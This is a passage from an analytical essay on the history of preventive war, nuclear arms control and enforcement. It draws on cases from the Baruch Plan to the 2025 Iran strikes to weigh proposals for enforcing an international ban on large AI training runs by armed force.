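Preventive war had supporters inside the American government. *Planning for Preventive War, 1945–1950* (Gentile, 2000) describes a December 1947 report to the Joint Chiefs of Staff from a board evaluating the 1946 atomic tests at Bikini Atoll. The board wanted the country to revise its "traditional attitudes toward what constitutes acts of aggression" so that American forces could attack before an enemy did serious damage. The Joint Chiefs sent the report to President Truman with these paragraphs bracketed for his attention and did not argue against the change.

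General Orvil Anderson, who ran the Air War College, had already argued in a report on the bombing of Japan that an enemy commits an act of war by building a force intended to destroy America, so destroying that force first is defence. Nick Bostrom made the same kind of argument in 2002, claiming that developing a dangerous technology without safeguards is itself aggression. Under both arguments, the attacker decides what the other side's weapons or machines are for.

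In August 1950, two months into the Korean War, Navy Secretary Francis Matthews said in a speech in Boston that the United States should be willing to pay any price for world peace, "even the price of instituting a war to compel cooperation for peace". Soon afterwards Anderson told a reporter that, given the order, he could "break up Russia's five A-bomb nests in a week". Liberty and Power's *Quote of the Day* (2006) reproduces the interview, in which he added that he could explain to Christ that he "had saved civilization". The Air Force chief of staff, Hoyt Vandenberg, removed Anderson from his post, while Matthews, a civilian, remained Navy secretary for nearly another year.

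Truman wrote in his memoirs that "You don't 'prevent' anything by war except peace." Gentile cautions that Truman wrote this after deterrence had become the accepted policy. The military plans of 1945 to 1950 aimed to win a war by quickly destroying Soviet industry with atomic bombs, and attacking first would have suited them well. But a plan for fighting a war is weaker evidence of intent than a proposal to start one, and Truman never approved such a proposal.

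### Why the government said no

The reasons are clearest in the National Security Council's *NSC 68*, a secret policy paper of April 1950. It compares current policy, isolation, war, and a rapid build-up of the West's military, political and economic strength. *NSC 68* recommends the build-up rather than war, although its alarm about the Soviet Union matches Russell's.

Their first reason was military. They estimated that an atomic attack would be a powerful blow but would not by itself make the Kremlin surrender. Soviet forces could still take most or all of Europe and Asia, and the long war that followed would ruin the free countries the United States was trying to protect.

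They also thought that a surprise attack would be "repugnant to many Americans" and that the shock of responsibility for it would be "morally corrosive". Many Americans, and a larger share of people abroad, would doubt that the war was just or that America had honestly tried to make peace, which would make it hard to build a satisfactory international order afterwards. Victory would bring the United States "little if at all closer to victory in the fundamental ideological conflict". Most of this concerns what people would think of the attack and how they would behave as a result, so an official could accept it without believing that the attack was wrong in itself.

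The paper also excludes Russell's policy, assuming without argument that Washington was "not prepared to threaten" an atomic attack to force agreements on the Soviet Union. It makes an exception for preemption. If a Soviet attack was on its way, American forces should try to strike before it landed.

Dwight Eisenhower reopened the question of preventive war after the Soviet Union tested a thermonuclear device in August 1953. In a memorandum to Secretary of State John Foster Dulles on 8 September, he worried that the cost of permanent readiness might drive the country to war or some form of dictatorship. In that case, he wrote, Americans would have to consider whether their duty to future generations required them to start a war at the best moment they could choose. He questioned whether the government could always rule out preventive war, but did not propose one.

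In 1954 a study group working for the Joint Chiefs suggested deliberately bringing on a war before Soviet thermonuclear weapons became a serious danger. The army's chief of staff, Matthew Ridgway, objected that this was contrary to the nation's founding principles. Eisenhower objected because of what would come after, asking senior officers in June what they would do with a victory that left everything from the Elbe to Vladivostok in ruins, without government or communications. In August he told reporters that he would not listen seriously to anyone who proposed preventive war. In December his officials drafted a basic national security policy stating that the United States and its allies must reject preventive war and any act intended to provoke war.

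He was still willing to use nuclear weapons first once a conflict had begun. In a memorandum of 8 December 1954, the White House (1954) recorded his view that American forces could stay in Europe only if the United States remained free to use nuclear weapons first. The decision also did not bind his successors, who considered attacking China's nuclear programme in the early 1960s.

### Annihilation or Soviet rule

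Once both sides had hydrogen bombs, neither could win a war without heavy losses, and the argument turned to whether resisting the Soviet Union was worth the risk of annihilation. Russell had changed his mind about war by then, and in 1955 he and Albert Einstein issued a manifesto asking governments to renounce war as a way of settling disputes. Blitz (2000), in *Russell, Einstein and the Philosophy of Non-Absolute Pacifism*, notes that the manifesto was the first joint declaration against nuclear war by Communist and non-Communist scientists.

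In 1958 Russell debated the American philosopher Sidney Hook in *The New Leader*, a magazine of the anti-Communist left. Russell held that if the Soviet Union refused every reasonable disarmament agreement, the West should disarm alone, even if this led to Soviet rule over the whole world. He argued that tyrannies eventually soften or fall, while extinction is permanent. As Blitz points out, Russell was campaigning for disarmament by agreement and preferred submission to war only if no other option was left.

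Hook answered that if the West announced it would rather submit than fight, it would soon face a demand to submit. He thought that being ready to risk nuclear war gave the West the best chance of avoiding both war and surrender. If that failed, he would still choose to resist, because he did not think survival was worth every sacrifice. The German philosopher Karl Jaspers argued similarly in a book on the atomic bomb, also from 1958. He wrote that totalitarian rule threatened whatever made life worth living, just as the bomb threatened life itself. He would not say that survival must always come first, though he hoped that a change in moral and political thinking would spare people the choice.

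Much of this disagreement is about how long Soviet rule would have lasted. A world regime that nobody could ever remove would be an existential catastrophe under the definition used earlier, and it might be reasonable to risk a great deal to prevent it. If the regime would have fallen within a century, Russell's ranking is much easier to defend. The Soviet Union collapsed in 1991, which favours Russell, although a Soviet state with no foreign rivals might have lasted longer. Submission also might not have removed the danger of nuclear war, since Soviet and Chinese troops fought each other on their border in 1969, when both countries had nuclear weapons.

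The two sides could also share values but disagree about numbers. Suppose that annihilation is 20 times as bad as Soviet rule, and that unilateral disarmament has a 50% chance of leading to Soviet rule. Resistance has a better expected result than disarmament only if it adds less than a 2.5% risk of annihilation. Someone who thinks annihilation is only twice as bad as Soviet rule could accept a risk of up to 25%.

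### Herman Kahn's levels of death

Russell and Hook mostly argued as if nuclear war would kill everyone. Herman Kahn, a physicist at RAND, thought this assumption was careless. In *On Thermonuclear War* (1960), he set out a range of possible outcomes of such a war for the United States, which he called tragic but distinguishable.

| American deaths | Kahn's estimate of the time to economic recovery |
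| --- | --- |
| 2 million | 1 year |
| 5 million | 2 years |
| 10 million | 5 years |
| 20 million | 10 years |
| 40 million | 20 years |
| 80 million | 50 years |
| 160 million | 100 years |

Kahn argued that a government should care how bad the outcome of a nuclear war would be, and that shelters and other preparations could make it less severe. He also asked Americans how many American deaths they would accept to keep the promise to defend Europe. Their answers ranged from 10 million to 60 million, about a third of the population, with most near the upper end.

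Kahn was right that a war that kills 2 million people is less bad than one that kills 160 million, though critics accused him of making mass murder respectable. In the inequality *p* × *s* × *E* > *r* × *W*, the harm of the war, *W*, can therefore vary widely. His estimates of recovery times are much weaker. He had no war in which both sides used nuclear weapons to check them against, and he wrote two decades before scientists seriously studied how smoke from burning cities might cool the climate and destroy harvests.

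### The Cuban missile crisis

Kahn took the comparison between nuclear brinkmanship and the game of chicken from Russell, who used it in 1959 to condemn both governments. Russell predicted that losing face would eventually seem worse than annihilation, and then neither driver would swerve. Lackey thinks the comparison shows why nobody should play the game but gives little help to a government that cannot get out of it. If one side sees that the other understands the danger, it has a reason to hold firm and wait for the other to swerve.

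In October 1962 John F. Kennedy learned that the Soviet Union was installing nuclear missiles in Cuba. The Joint Chiefs wanted to bomb the missiles. This would have been a preventive attack, since nobody thought a launch was imminent. The president's brother Robert compared it to Pearl Harbor. Kennedy chose a naval blockade, demanded that the Soviets remove the missiles, and prepared an invasion in case they refused. He later told an aide that the chance of war had been between one in three and even.

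The Cuban missile crisis is the clearest case of a government knowingly accepting a nuclear risk to remove a weapon. It resembles claim (a), accepting some risk of nuclear war to enforce a limit, except that no treaty banned the missiles. The Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, agreed to withdraw them after Kennedy promised not to invade Cuba and secretly agreed to remove American missiles from Turkey. Those concessions fit Kennan's advice to leave the Kremlin a way to comply without humiliation. They also make the crisis poor evidence that a threat alone would have worked.

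Kennedy's estimate of the risk also left out dangers he did not know about. A leader who decides that a one-in-three risk is worth taking can therefore be taking a larger one. More than 40,000 Soviet troops were in Cuba, several times the American estimate, and they had short-range nuclear weapons that they might have used against an invasion. On 27 October American ships tried to force a Soviet submarine to the surface without knowing that it carried a nuclear torpedo.

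### The forecasts and what happened

| Who | Forecast | Outcome |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Russell, 1945 | A Soviet atomic bomb within a few years, and later a fusion bomb | Correct: 1949, and the early 1950s |
| Russell, 1948 | A war between Russia and America | No direct war |
| Russell, 1948 | A lasting division of the world is unlikely, and a Russian return to capitalism highly improbable | Both happened |
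| Von Neumann, late 1940s | War with Russia is a question of when, not whether | No direct war |
| Russell, 1959 | Brinkmanship will sooner or later end in destruction | Several crises, no nuclear war so far |

Russell predicted technology much better than politics. Leslie Groves, the general who had directed the American bomb project, expected no Soviet bomb before 1965. But Russell gave too little weight to the possibility of long coexistence, as Perkins also observes, even though he preferred coexistence to war.

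People who feared a nuclear war may have been right about the risk even though no war came, because a likely event can still fail to happen. The Soviet Union and the United States faced each other with nuclear weapons for about 42 years, from 1949 to 1991. If the chance of nuclear war had been 10% each year, they would have had only about a 1% chance of avoiding one for the whole period. That chance would have been about 12% if the yearly risk were 5%, and about 66% if it were 1%. Survival is strong evidence against von Neumann's near-certainty, but weak evidence against an estimate of 1% a year, which adds up to about a one-in-three chance of nuclear war over the whole period. Judging the risk from survival may also be biased, since a large enough war would have left few people to conclude that the pessimists had been right.

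A much smaller war in 1948 could, in principle, have been a lesser evil than a one-in-three chance of thermonuclear war, but only if it did less than about a third of the harm of the later war and prevented that war for good. The second condition is harder to meet. In 1949 an American military study, the Harmon Report, examined a planned atomic attack on seventy Soviet cities. According to Gentile, it concluded that the attack would destroy 30 to 40% of Soviet industry but might unite the population and strengthen its will to fight. The surviving scientists would have had strong reason to build a bomb, and the United States would have had to occupy the country or keep attacking it to stop them.

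## Arms-control agreements and how they were enforced

Yudkowsky and the MIRI draft treaty both assume that a ban on dangerous AI must be backed by armed force. Governments have tried to ban or limit dangerous technologies since 1946, and they have responded to suspected cheating in very different ways. Force sometimes got inspectors into a country that had kept them out, but it was a poor substitute for inspectors. No government has used force to enforce a ban against a nuclear-armed country.

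### The Baruch Plan

In March 1946 a committee under two American officials, Dean Acheson and David Lilienthal, proposed that a UN authority own the uranium mines and the plants that could make bomb material. Zaidi and Dafoe (2021), in *International Control of Powerful Technology*, explain that the committee did not think inspection alone would be enough. It also wanted the plants spread among many countries, so that no country would be far ahead if the system broke down and governments seized the plants on their own soil.

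Bernard Baruch, the financier President Truman had chosen as the American negotiator, adapted this proposal and added penalties for violations. *The Baruch Plan* (Baruch, 1946), which he presented to the UN Atomic Energy Commission on 14 June, called for the new authority to own or manage every activity that might threaten world security. The authority would license and inspect safer work, such as research reactors, and it alone could do research on atomic explosives.

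International ownership would make inspection easier, because inspectors would not have to judge what a plant was for. If anyone but the international authority ran a dangerous plant, that alone would show a violation. Time's *International Faces to the Sun* reported that the Acheson committee thought it almost impossible to hide the whole process of making a bomb, from mine to finished weapon.

Baruch estimated that a government that seized one of the authority's plants might build a bomb within 12 months, which left little time for debate. He wanted "immediate, swift, and sure punishment" for violators and wanted the five permanent members of the Security Council to give up their veto in such cases. He left governments to agree on the penalties, which, according to Zaidi and Dafoe, could have included atomic attack.

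A survey of uranium deposits, including those in the Soviet Union, would come first. Last, and only when the system of control and punishment was working, the United States would stop making bombs, dispose of the ones it had, and hand over what it knew about making them.

Five days later the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed the opposite order. Under his plan, governments would ban atomic weapons immediately and destroy them within three months, each country would punish its own violators, and the veto would stay. Smith (1946), the American ambassador in Moscow, called this "thoroughly disingenuous" in *The Ambassador in the Soviet Union (Smith) to the Secretary of State* and said it obscured the basic issue, inspection. In August Gromyko said no inspection could guarantee peace, according to the newspaper report *Atomic Energy Control*.

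The Soviet Union later softened its stated position. Wilson Center's *The Soviet Union and the Baruch Plan* describes cables in which Stalin approved a proposal for permanent inspection bodies under the Security Council, where he would still have had a veto. At the end of December the commission endorsed Baruch's proposals by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining. But Moscow could block them in the Security Council, so the plan was "a dead letter by early 1947", according to OSTI's *International Control*, a US government history.

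The Soviet Union objected in large part to the order of the steps. Henry Wallace, the American commerce secretary, told Truman that the Soviet Union had only two bargaining advantages, American ignorance of its scientific progress and of its uranium. The plan required it to give up both at the start, after which the United States could withdraw and keep its bombs. Soviet officials also expected the United States to dominate the authority.

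Inspectors could also have supplied a list of targets. Some Americans were publicly calling for a preventive attack on the Soviet Union, so Moscow had reason to fear that whoever learned where its atomic plants were might bomb them. The threat of force made inspection harder for Moscow to accept.

A gentler plan would probably have failed too. In August 1945 Stalin had begun a crash programme to build a bomb, and Gromyko said forty years later that he was certain Stalin would never have given it up. The case is better evidence about the punishment clause. Acheson and the columnist Walter Lippmann thought Baruch's fight over the veto was pointless, because if a great power broke the treaty, the others could go to war whatever the Security Council decided. The permission to attack in MIRI's draft has the same weakness, since it does little to make governments more willing to bomb a nuclear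 power.

### The Non-Proliferation Treaty

The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), which took effect in 1970, kept the UN Security Council veto and left nuclear plants under national control. It recognises five nuclear powers. All other members promise not to acquire nuclear weapons and to accept inspections by the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA). In return, they get access to civilian nuclear technology and a promise from the five to negotiate towards disarmament.

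According to Fisher (2023), when inspectors find a violation, the director general of the International Atomic Energy Agency reports it to the agency's Board of Governors. The board calls on the country to correct the violation and must report the case to the UN Security Council. It can also suspend the agency's technical help. Stronger measures are up to the Council, where any of the five permanent members, all nuclear powers, can veto them.

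The nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty has worked better than many people expected. In 1963 President Kennedy feared that 15 to 25 countries might have nuclear weapons by the 1970s, but in 2026 only nine have them. Reuters' *Factbox-What is the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty?* (2026) counts 191 members. India, Pakistan and Israel never joined, and North Korea is the only country that joined and then built a bomb. The treaty is only part of the reason so few countries have nuclear weapons, since many that could have built them relied on American protection instead.

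North Korea shows how slowly the system can work. *UN Security Council's Waning Role in Addressing Nuclear Nonproliferation* (Mutalov, 2025) describes how inspectors found gaps in the country's declaration of its nuclear material in 1992. North Korea refused a special inspection and announced in March 1993 that it would leave the treaty. The Security Council passed a resolution that only "called upon" it to reconsider. A 1994 deal with the United States froze North Korea's plutonium production for about eight years but did not stop a secret uranium programme. North Korea left the treaty in 2003. The Council imposed an arms embargo and other sanctions only after the country tested a bomb in October 2006.

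Three months before the test, Russia and China had insisted on weakening the legal basis of a resolution on North Korean missiles. Here, too, the possibility of force hindered a milder measure, because both countries feared that the United States would treat a stronger text as permission to enforce it alone, perhaps by military means.

Two decades of sanctions have not disarmed North Korea, and someone could cite this as evidence that a ban needs force. But attacking the country in the 1990s would have been dangerous even if it had no nuclear weapons, because its artillery could already shell Seoul.

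The NPT's record would also be inadequate for a technology as dangerous as Yudkowsky considers superintelligence to be. The world has survived one successful cheat, but he believes it would not survive one superintelligence. If each of 190 countries had a 0.5% chance of cheating successfully, the chance that at least one would do so would be about 61%. Far fewer countries could cheat on an AI agreement, because few could build a frontier data centre.

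Iran is the current test of enforcement. On 12 June 2025 the IAEA's board declared it in breach over old traces of uranium at undeclared sites. Israel attacked the next day, and the United States joined later that month. According to the Arms Control Association's *IAEA Reports Iran to UN Security Council* (2026), Iran has since refused to let inspectors into the bombed facilities, and its ambassador says safe access is "materially impossible" because of the strikes. The IAEA can no longer account for Iran's enriched uranium, some of which is close to weapons grade.

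On 9 September 2026 the board voted by 23 to 3 to report Iran to the Security Council. Russia and China voted against, so the Council is unlikely to act. Kossaify (2026) reports in *UN sanctions committee paralyzed as nuclear watchdog refers Iran to Security Council* that the two were already blocking the committee that oversees sanctions on Iran. Iranian lawmakers have submitted a bill to leave the NPT, according to Press TV's *Iranian lawmakers push for NPT withdrawal, submit bill to Parliament's Presiding Board* (2026). Iran's president says he would accept inspections as part of a wider agreement. The bombing of the enrichment plants left outsiders knowing less about what remains.

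### The Biological Weapons Convention

The Biological Weapons Convention, in force since 1975, bans the development, production and stockpiling of biological weapons but has no inspectors. Complaints go to the Security Council, where the accused state may have a veto.

The Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention in 1972 and soon began to expand its secret weapons programme, which eventually employed tens of thousands of people, many of them in institutes that officially did civilian research. In 1979 anthrax leaked from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed more than 60 people. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat, and Western experts argued for years about whether to believe them. Western governments learned the scale of the programme only after Vladimir Pasechnik, who had run one of the institutes, defected to Britain in 1989. Britain and the United States pressed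 the Soviet leadership in private, and in 1992 the new Russian president, Boris Yeltsin, admitted that the programme existed and ordered it to end.

Force played no part in this, and it is hard to see how it could have helped. Before 1989 Western governments did not know what many of the Soviet institutes were doing, and the Soviet Union had thousands of nuclear warheads. Inspectors might have done better, but their work would have been difficult because a vaccine factory and an anthrax factory use much of the same equipment.

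### The disarmament of Iraq

Armed force backed weapons inspections in Iraq from the start. After an American-led coalition drove Iraqi troops out of Kuwait in 1991, the Security Council ordered Iraq to give up its nuclear, chemical and biological weapons programmes and its longer-range missiles under international supervision.

Iraq already belonged to the NPT. IAEA inspectors had visited its declared sites through the 1980s without discovering a large secret effort to enrich uranium. After the war they could search almost anywhere, and they found and destroyed equipment that the coalition's bombing had missed. Iraq obstructed and lied to them, and did not admit until 1995 that it had made biological weapons. But because Iraq had been defeated and was under severe sanctions, it could not keep them out completely, and by the mid-1990s little was left of its programmes.

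Bombing later ended the inspectors' access to Iraq. In December 1998, after the inspectors reported that Iraq was not cooperating, the United States and Britain bombed the country for four days. The inspectors had left just beforehand, and Iraq did not let them back for almost four years. During that time Western intelligence agencies had to guess what Iraq was doing and got it wrong.

In late 2002, with American forces gathering nearby, Iraq readmitted the inspectors. Hans Blix, who led the search for chemical and biological weapons, gave the military pressure much of the credit. His teams found no stockpiles, but the United States and its allies invaded in March 2003, before the inspectors had finished. An American-led survey of the occupied country then concluded that Iraq had destroyed its undeclared chemical weapons in 1991 and had not restarted its nuclear programme. The war and the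 violence that followed it killed well over 100,000 civilians.

Part of the trouble was that Iraq could not easily prove it had disarmed, because it had destroyed many weapons in secret, without inspectors or complete records. Saddam Hussein also told American interrogators that he had not wanted to look weak to Iran.

Any enforcement by force risks attacking a country that was falsely accused, which could start a war without preventing any cheating. Suppose that one country in 20 is cheating, and that intelligence agencies catch 90% of the cheats but also wrongly accuse 5% of the honest countries. Just over half of the countries they accuse will be innocent. These figures are invented, but the share of false accusations will be high whenever cheating is rare and the evidence is imperfect.

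### What carries over to a ban on large training runs

Large data centres are easier to find than most weapons plants. A cluster of 100,000 H100 chips needs roughly 140 megawatts, about as much as 100,000 American homes, and satellites can see the buildings and their cooling equipment. The supply chain is also narrow. *Artificial Intelligence and Global Security* (Ferguson, 2026) includes advanced chip factories, lithography machines (which print the circuits on chips) and electricity among the physical limits on AI. Tracking chips from the factory would be similar to Baruch's proposal to track uranium from the mine.

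Satellite images cannot show what the chips are computing, though. A data centre training a forbidden model looks much like one answering customers' questions, which is the same problem as with the vaccine factory. Checking would require inspectors inside the building or monitoring devices on the chips, and either might expose company secrets. A register of data centres would also serve as a list of targets. MIRI's draft treaty requires such a register and permits attacks, so it gives a suspicious government the same reason to refuse that Stalin had.

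Algorithms are even harder to control than pathogens, because anyone can copy them for free and send them abroad in seconds. Better algorithms also shrink the computing cluster needed to violate a ban, so a ban might resemble the NPT at first, with large facilities to inspect, and become more like the Biological Weapons Convention over time.

Zaidi and Dafoe point to two further differences. First, private companies develop most AI and already earn money from it, whereas governments controlled the atomic industry in the 1940s. Second, a nuclear power that can retaliate after any attack gains little from more warheads, so it can accept a limit more easily, but AI has no obvious point at which more of it stops being useful to a military.

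The countries that matter most for AI are nuclear powers, so Iraq is a poor model for enforcement. The United States and the Soviet Union offer a closer precedent. In 1983 American satellites spotted a large radar near Krasnoyarsk in Siberia that violated the 1972 treaty limiting missile defences. The United States complained for years and refused to sign new strategic arms agreements until Moscow dealt with the radar. In 1989 the Soviet Union admitted the violation and agreed to dismantle it. Six years was a tolerable wait for a radar, but a similar delay might be far too long for an AI training run, which takes months.

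### The US–China talks of 2026

Any ban on large training runs would need both the United States and China to take part. According to CNAS, Trump and Xi discussed AI in Beijing in May 2026 and told their officials to set up a channel for further talks. *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests* (Chow, 2026) reports that former American officials argue such talks would also help Washington learn about China's advances and vulnerabilities.

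The US and China met in September during wider trade negotiations. Lim and Kok (2026), in *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety*, report that they agreed to keep talking and proposed a system for notifying each other of AI incidents that threaten national security. Xinhua's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) called the exchanges "candid, in-depth and constructive". Roytburg (2026), in *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails*, observed that Trump was publicly rejecting AI guardrails at the time.

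By the time he met Xi in Shenzhen in November, Trump was saying the two countries needed some "joint guardrails". Thorbecke (2026), in *The AI arms race has a new front*, notes that Trump gave no details and that China, in its account, said only that AI should remain under human control.

Neither government has publicly proposed a cap on training runs, inspections of data centres or penalties for violations, so enforcement has not come up in public. An incident alert needs none of these, because both sides benefit from using it honestly. It could reduce the chance that one side mistakes an accident for an attack, but it would not reveal a secret project. Washington and Moscow set up their hotline in 1963, nine years before their first treaty limiting nuclear missiles.

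## Attacks on nuclear programmes and data centres

Governments have attacked nuclear facilities more than a dozen times since 1942 to stop a rival's nuclear programme, and have planned many other attacks that they never carried out. These cases are the best evidence on the third premise, that force would stop a technology or usefully delay it. The important facts in each case are what the attacker feared, how much it knew, how much time it gained and what the target did next. The rejected plans matter as much as the raids, because leaders tended to reject the attacks that looked most dangerous.

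### American plans against China, 1963–64

President Kennedy thought China's first nuclear test might be the worst event of the 1960s, one of his advisers recalled. *Whether to "Strangle the Baby in the Cradle"* (Burr and Richelson, 2000) uses declassified records to trace what Kennedy and his successor, Lyndon Johnson, considered doing about it. According to William Foster, the head of his arms control agency, Kennedy mused that it "wouldn't be too hard" to have "an anonymous airplane" destroy the Chinese facilities, since he believed there were only a couple.

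Other officials had similar ideas. *The United States and the Chinese Nuclear Program, 1960-1964* (Burr and Richelson, 2001) describes an April 1963 study in which the Joint Chiefs of Staff listed ways to make China accept a nuclear test ban, ranging from diplomatic pressure to nuclear attacks on its weapons plants. The Chiefs saw "no guarantee" that even open force would work. *The possibility of an accidental drop on Chinese nuclear facilities* (National Security Archive, 2014) reproduces a diary entry about a White House meeting that June. The entry mentions the idea of an "accidental drop" on the plants, but the State Department's published record omits the passage.

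Kennedy hoped to act with the Soviet Union, which had quarrelled with China. Khrushchev showed no interest when Kennedy raised the subject in 1961, and Soviet officials turned down further approaches in 1963.

Robert Johnson, a planner at the State Department, was the first civilian official to examine an attack on China's nuclear programme in detail. He began by assessing the harm a Chinese bomb would do, and in October 1963 he argued that a small Chinese arsenal would not change the balance of power in Asia. Since China could not hit America with its weapons but was within reach of American ones, its leaders would probably keep the bomb to deter attacks on their own territory. Robert Komer, on the National Security Council staff, concluded that if Johnson was right, there was "less incentive for us" to attack.

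Johnson's second study, of April 1964, dealt with the attack itself. He thought an attack would "buy some time", perhaps four or five years, after which China would probably rebuild underground behind stronger air defences. The United States might not know where all the important plants were, and China might retaliate against Taiwan or American bases. The main benefit would be that India would have less immediate reason to build a bomb and Japan might hold back too. George Rathjens, an official at the arms control agency, later objected that Johnson had given this benefit too little weight. He also argued that the United States would suffer much more than China from losing two or three of its largest cities.

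By September 1964 satellite photographs showed that the Chinese test site was nearly ready. On 15 September President Johnson's senior advisers decided that it would be better to let China test than to make an "unprovoked" attack alone. The president, who was running for election on a peace platform, agreed. The advisers were still willing to consider a joint attack with the Soviet Union, or an attack if fighting with China broke out for other reasons. Ten days later the Soviet ambassador made clear that he took a Chinese bomb for granted. China tested one on 16 October.

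American intelligence badly misjudged China's nuclear programme. Analysts assumed that the first bomb would use plutonium, and in August 1964 they estimated that China would not have enough for a test until 1965. The bomb used enriched uranium instead. Robert Johnson had described the enrichment plant at Lanzhou as "incomplete and possibly incompleteable", but it had already produced weapons-grade uranium by mid-January 1964. On 15 October, the day before the test, CIA scientists predicted a test within six to eight months. An attack planned on these assumptions might have focused on the wrong plants.

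Burr and Richelson conclude that an attack would "undoubtedly" have done far more harm than good. Most of the evidence supports them. China promised never to use nuclear weapons first, and having the bomb did not lead it to attack its neighbours on a large scale. A five-year delay would have ended in 1969, when China would have had a fresh grievance against the United States and more reason to want a bomb. But "undoubtedly" is too strong, because some of the spread of nuclear weapons that worried Rathjens did happen. India tested a nuclear device in 1974, and China later helped Pakistan build a bomb.

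### The Soviet threat against China, 1969

By 1969 China had tested atomic and hydrogen bombs. In March that year Soviet and Chinese troops fought over Zhenbao, an island in the river between the two countries. According to the American research organisation CNA, Moscow then combined offers of talks with threats, and several times hinted at a nuclear strike on China's nuclear facilities. In August a Soviet diplomat in Washington asked an American official how the United States would react to an attack on those facilities.

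The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation's *Sino Soviet Border Dispute Fact Sheet* (2023) reports that these soundings convinced China's leaders that the threats were serious. They put their nuclear forces on full alert, the only time China has done so, and by October they had left Beijing. Border talks resumed that month and ended the crisis, although a settlement took more than another decade.

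Historians do not know whether the Soviet Union meant to attack. If it only wanted China to negotiate about the border, the threat worked. But the threat did nothing to slow China's nuclear programme, and it left a small, inexperienced nuclear force waiting for a surprise attack, so a false alarm might have led to a launch. A threat can add to *r*, the risk of nuclear war, even if nobody carries it out.

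Fuhrmann, in *Preventive War and the Spread of Nuclear Programs*, describes other plans that governments dropped. In the 1980s the Indian prime minister, Indira Gandhi, approved an attack on Pakistan's enrichment plant at Kahuta, but India called it off at the last minute. India never attacked the plant, partly because officials expected other countries to condemn it. In 1994 the Clinton administration considered bombing North Korea's nuclear plants. William Perry, then the defence secretary, later wrote that he and his colleagues had been "prepared to risk a war to stop" the North Korean programme. His position resembles claim (a), accepting some risk of nuclear war to enforce a treaty, but he mainly risked a conventional war. The likely military consequences helped to dissuade Washington from attacking, and a diplomatic agreement ended the crisis.

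### Osirak, 1981

On 7 June 1981 Israeli aircraft destroyed Iraq's Osirak reactor before it had started operating, killing ten Iraqi soldiers and one French civilian. Iran had bombed it in September 1980 but done little damage. Israel's prime minister, Menachem Begin, feared that Saddam Hussein would build atomic bombs and use them on Israel, and said after the raid that waiting would have led to another Holocaust. France had supplied the reactor openly for research, so Israel knew where it was but was uncertain what Iraq would do with it. The reactor was subject to international inspection and French officials insisted that it was unsuitable for weapons work, but it could in principle have produced plutonium.

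France never rebuilt the reactor, so Iraq lost that route to a bomb. People still argue about what the raid led Iraq to do instead. Målfrid Braut-Hegghammer, a Norwegian political scientist, used Iraqi records and scientists' accounts to conclude in 2011 that Iraq had no organised weapons programme before the raid, though some officials were interested in a bomb and some work was under way with little direction. Afterwards Saddam set up a secret programme to enrich uranium, and by 1991 Iraq was close to being able to make a weapon.

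Writers who say that the raid backfired often quote Khidhir Hamza, an Iraqi nuclear scientist who defected. He said the programme had grown from 400 people and $400 million to 7,000 people and $10 billion. These figures may be unreliable, because some of what Hamza said about Iraqi weapons before the 2003 invasion turned out to be false. Braut-Hegghammer's account does not depend on his figures.

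Defenders of the raid argue that Saddam already wanted a bomb. The American scholars Hal Brands and David Palkki found from captured Iraqi records that by the late 1970s he hoped nuclear weapons would let Iraq fight a long conventional war against Israel. Enriching uranium was also a slower and harder way to make a bomb, and Iraq still had none when it invaded Kuwait in 1990. Dick Cheney, the American defence secretary during the Gulf War, thanked Israel for making that war easier.

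Both sides may be right, since the raid probably closed Iraq's most advanced route to a bomb and also made Saddam try harder to find another. Yudkowsky argues that without it Iraq might have had nuclear weapons when it invaded Kuwait. That is possible, but he leaves out that Iraq would have had to take plutonium from a reactor that French technicians and international inspectors visited, or else expel them, which would have alarmed other countries. The secret enrichment effort gave much less warning. A policy brief from Harvard's Belfer Center identifies a general risk that attacks drive a programme underground and give outsiders a false sense of security. The Iraqi programme ended only through the 1991 war and the inspections that followed, and nobody in 1981 could have counted on either.

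### Syria, 2007

Israel's attack on a Syrian reactor in September 2007 is a better example for advocates of force. Syria was building the reactor in secret at al Kibar, with North Korean help, and Israel feared that it would produce plutonium for a bomb. Photographs from inside the building left little doubt that it was a reactor, but American intelligence agencies had low confidence that Syria had a weapons programme, partly because they had found no plant for extracting plutonium from the fuel.

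The Israeli prime minister, Ehud Olmert, asked President George W. Bush to bomb the site. Bush refused, and wrote in his memoirs that the Air Force could have destroyed it, "no sweat", but that attacking a country without warning or an announced justification would cause "severe blowback".

Israel then attacked alone, and Syria did not retaliate. Syria bulldozed what was left of the site, apparently to keep inspectors from learning more. Few foreign leaders complained about the attack. Israel did not publicly admit it until 2018, which made it easier for the Syrian government to do nothing.

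As far as anyone knows, Syria never rebuilt the reactor. Its civil war began in 2011 and Islamic State later captured the area, so the raid may have prevented something worse than Israel feared in 2007. The war also makes it hard to measure how long the raid delayed Syria's nuclear programme, because Syria might have abandoned the project even without the raid.

### Iran, 2025 and 2026

Iran was a much harder target than Iraq or Syria. It had several nuclear sites, one of them deep inside a mountain, and decades of experience building centrifuges, the machines that enrich uranium.

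Israel called its attack of 13 June 2025 preemptive. Under RAND's definitions it was preventive, because no Iranian attack was imminent. In March, American intelligence agencies had reported that Iran was not building a nuclear weapon. Israel disagreed, and pointed to what Iran could soon do. By the time of the attack, Iran had about 440 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60%, enough for about ten bombs if enriched further. On 22 June the United States joined the campaign and bombed three of Iran's main nuclear sites.

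The war lasted 12 days and killed more than 1,000 people in Iran and about 30 in Israel. Iran fired hundreds of missiles at Israel but answered the American bombing with a single attack on a base in Qatar, after giving warning. President Trump said that the United States had "obliterated" the enrichment plants. Official estimates of how long the attacks had delayed Iran's nuclear programme varied widely.

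| Who | When | Estimate |
| --- | --- | --- |
| US Defense Intelligence Agency, in a leaked early assessment | June 2025 | A delay of a few months |
| John Ratcliffe, director of the CIA | June 2025 | Years to rebuild several key facilities |
| Rafael Grossi, head of the IAEA | June 2025 | Some enrichment possible again within months |
| Pentagon spokesman | July 2025 | A delay of one to two years, probably nearer two |

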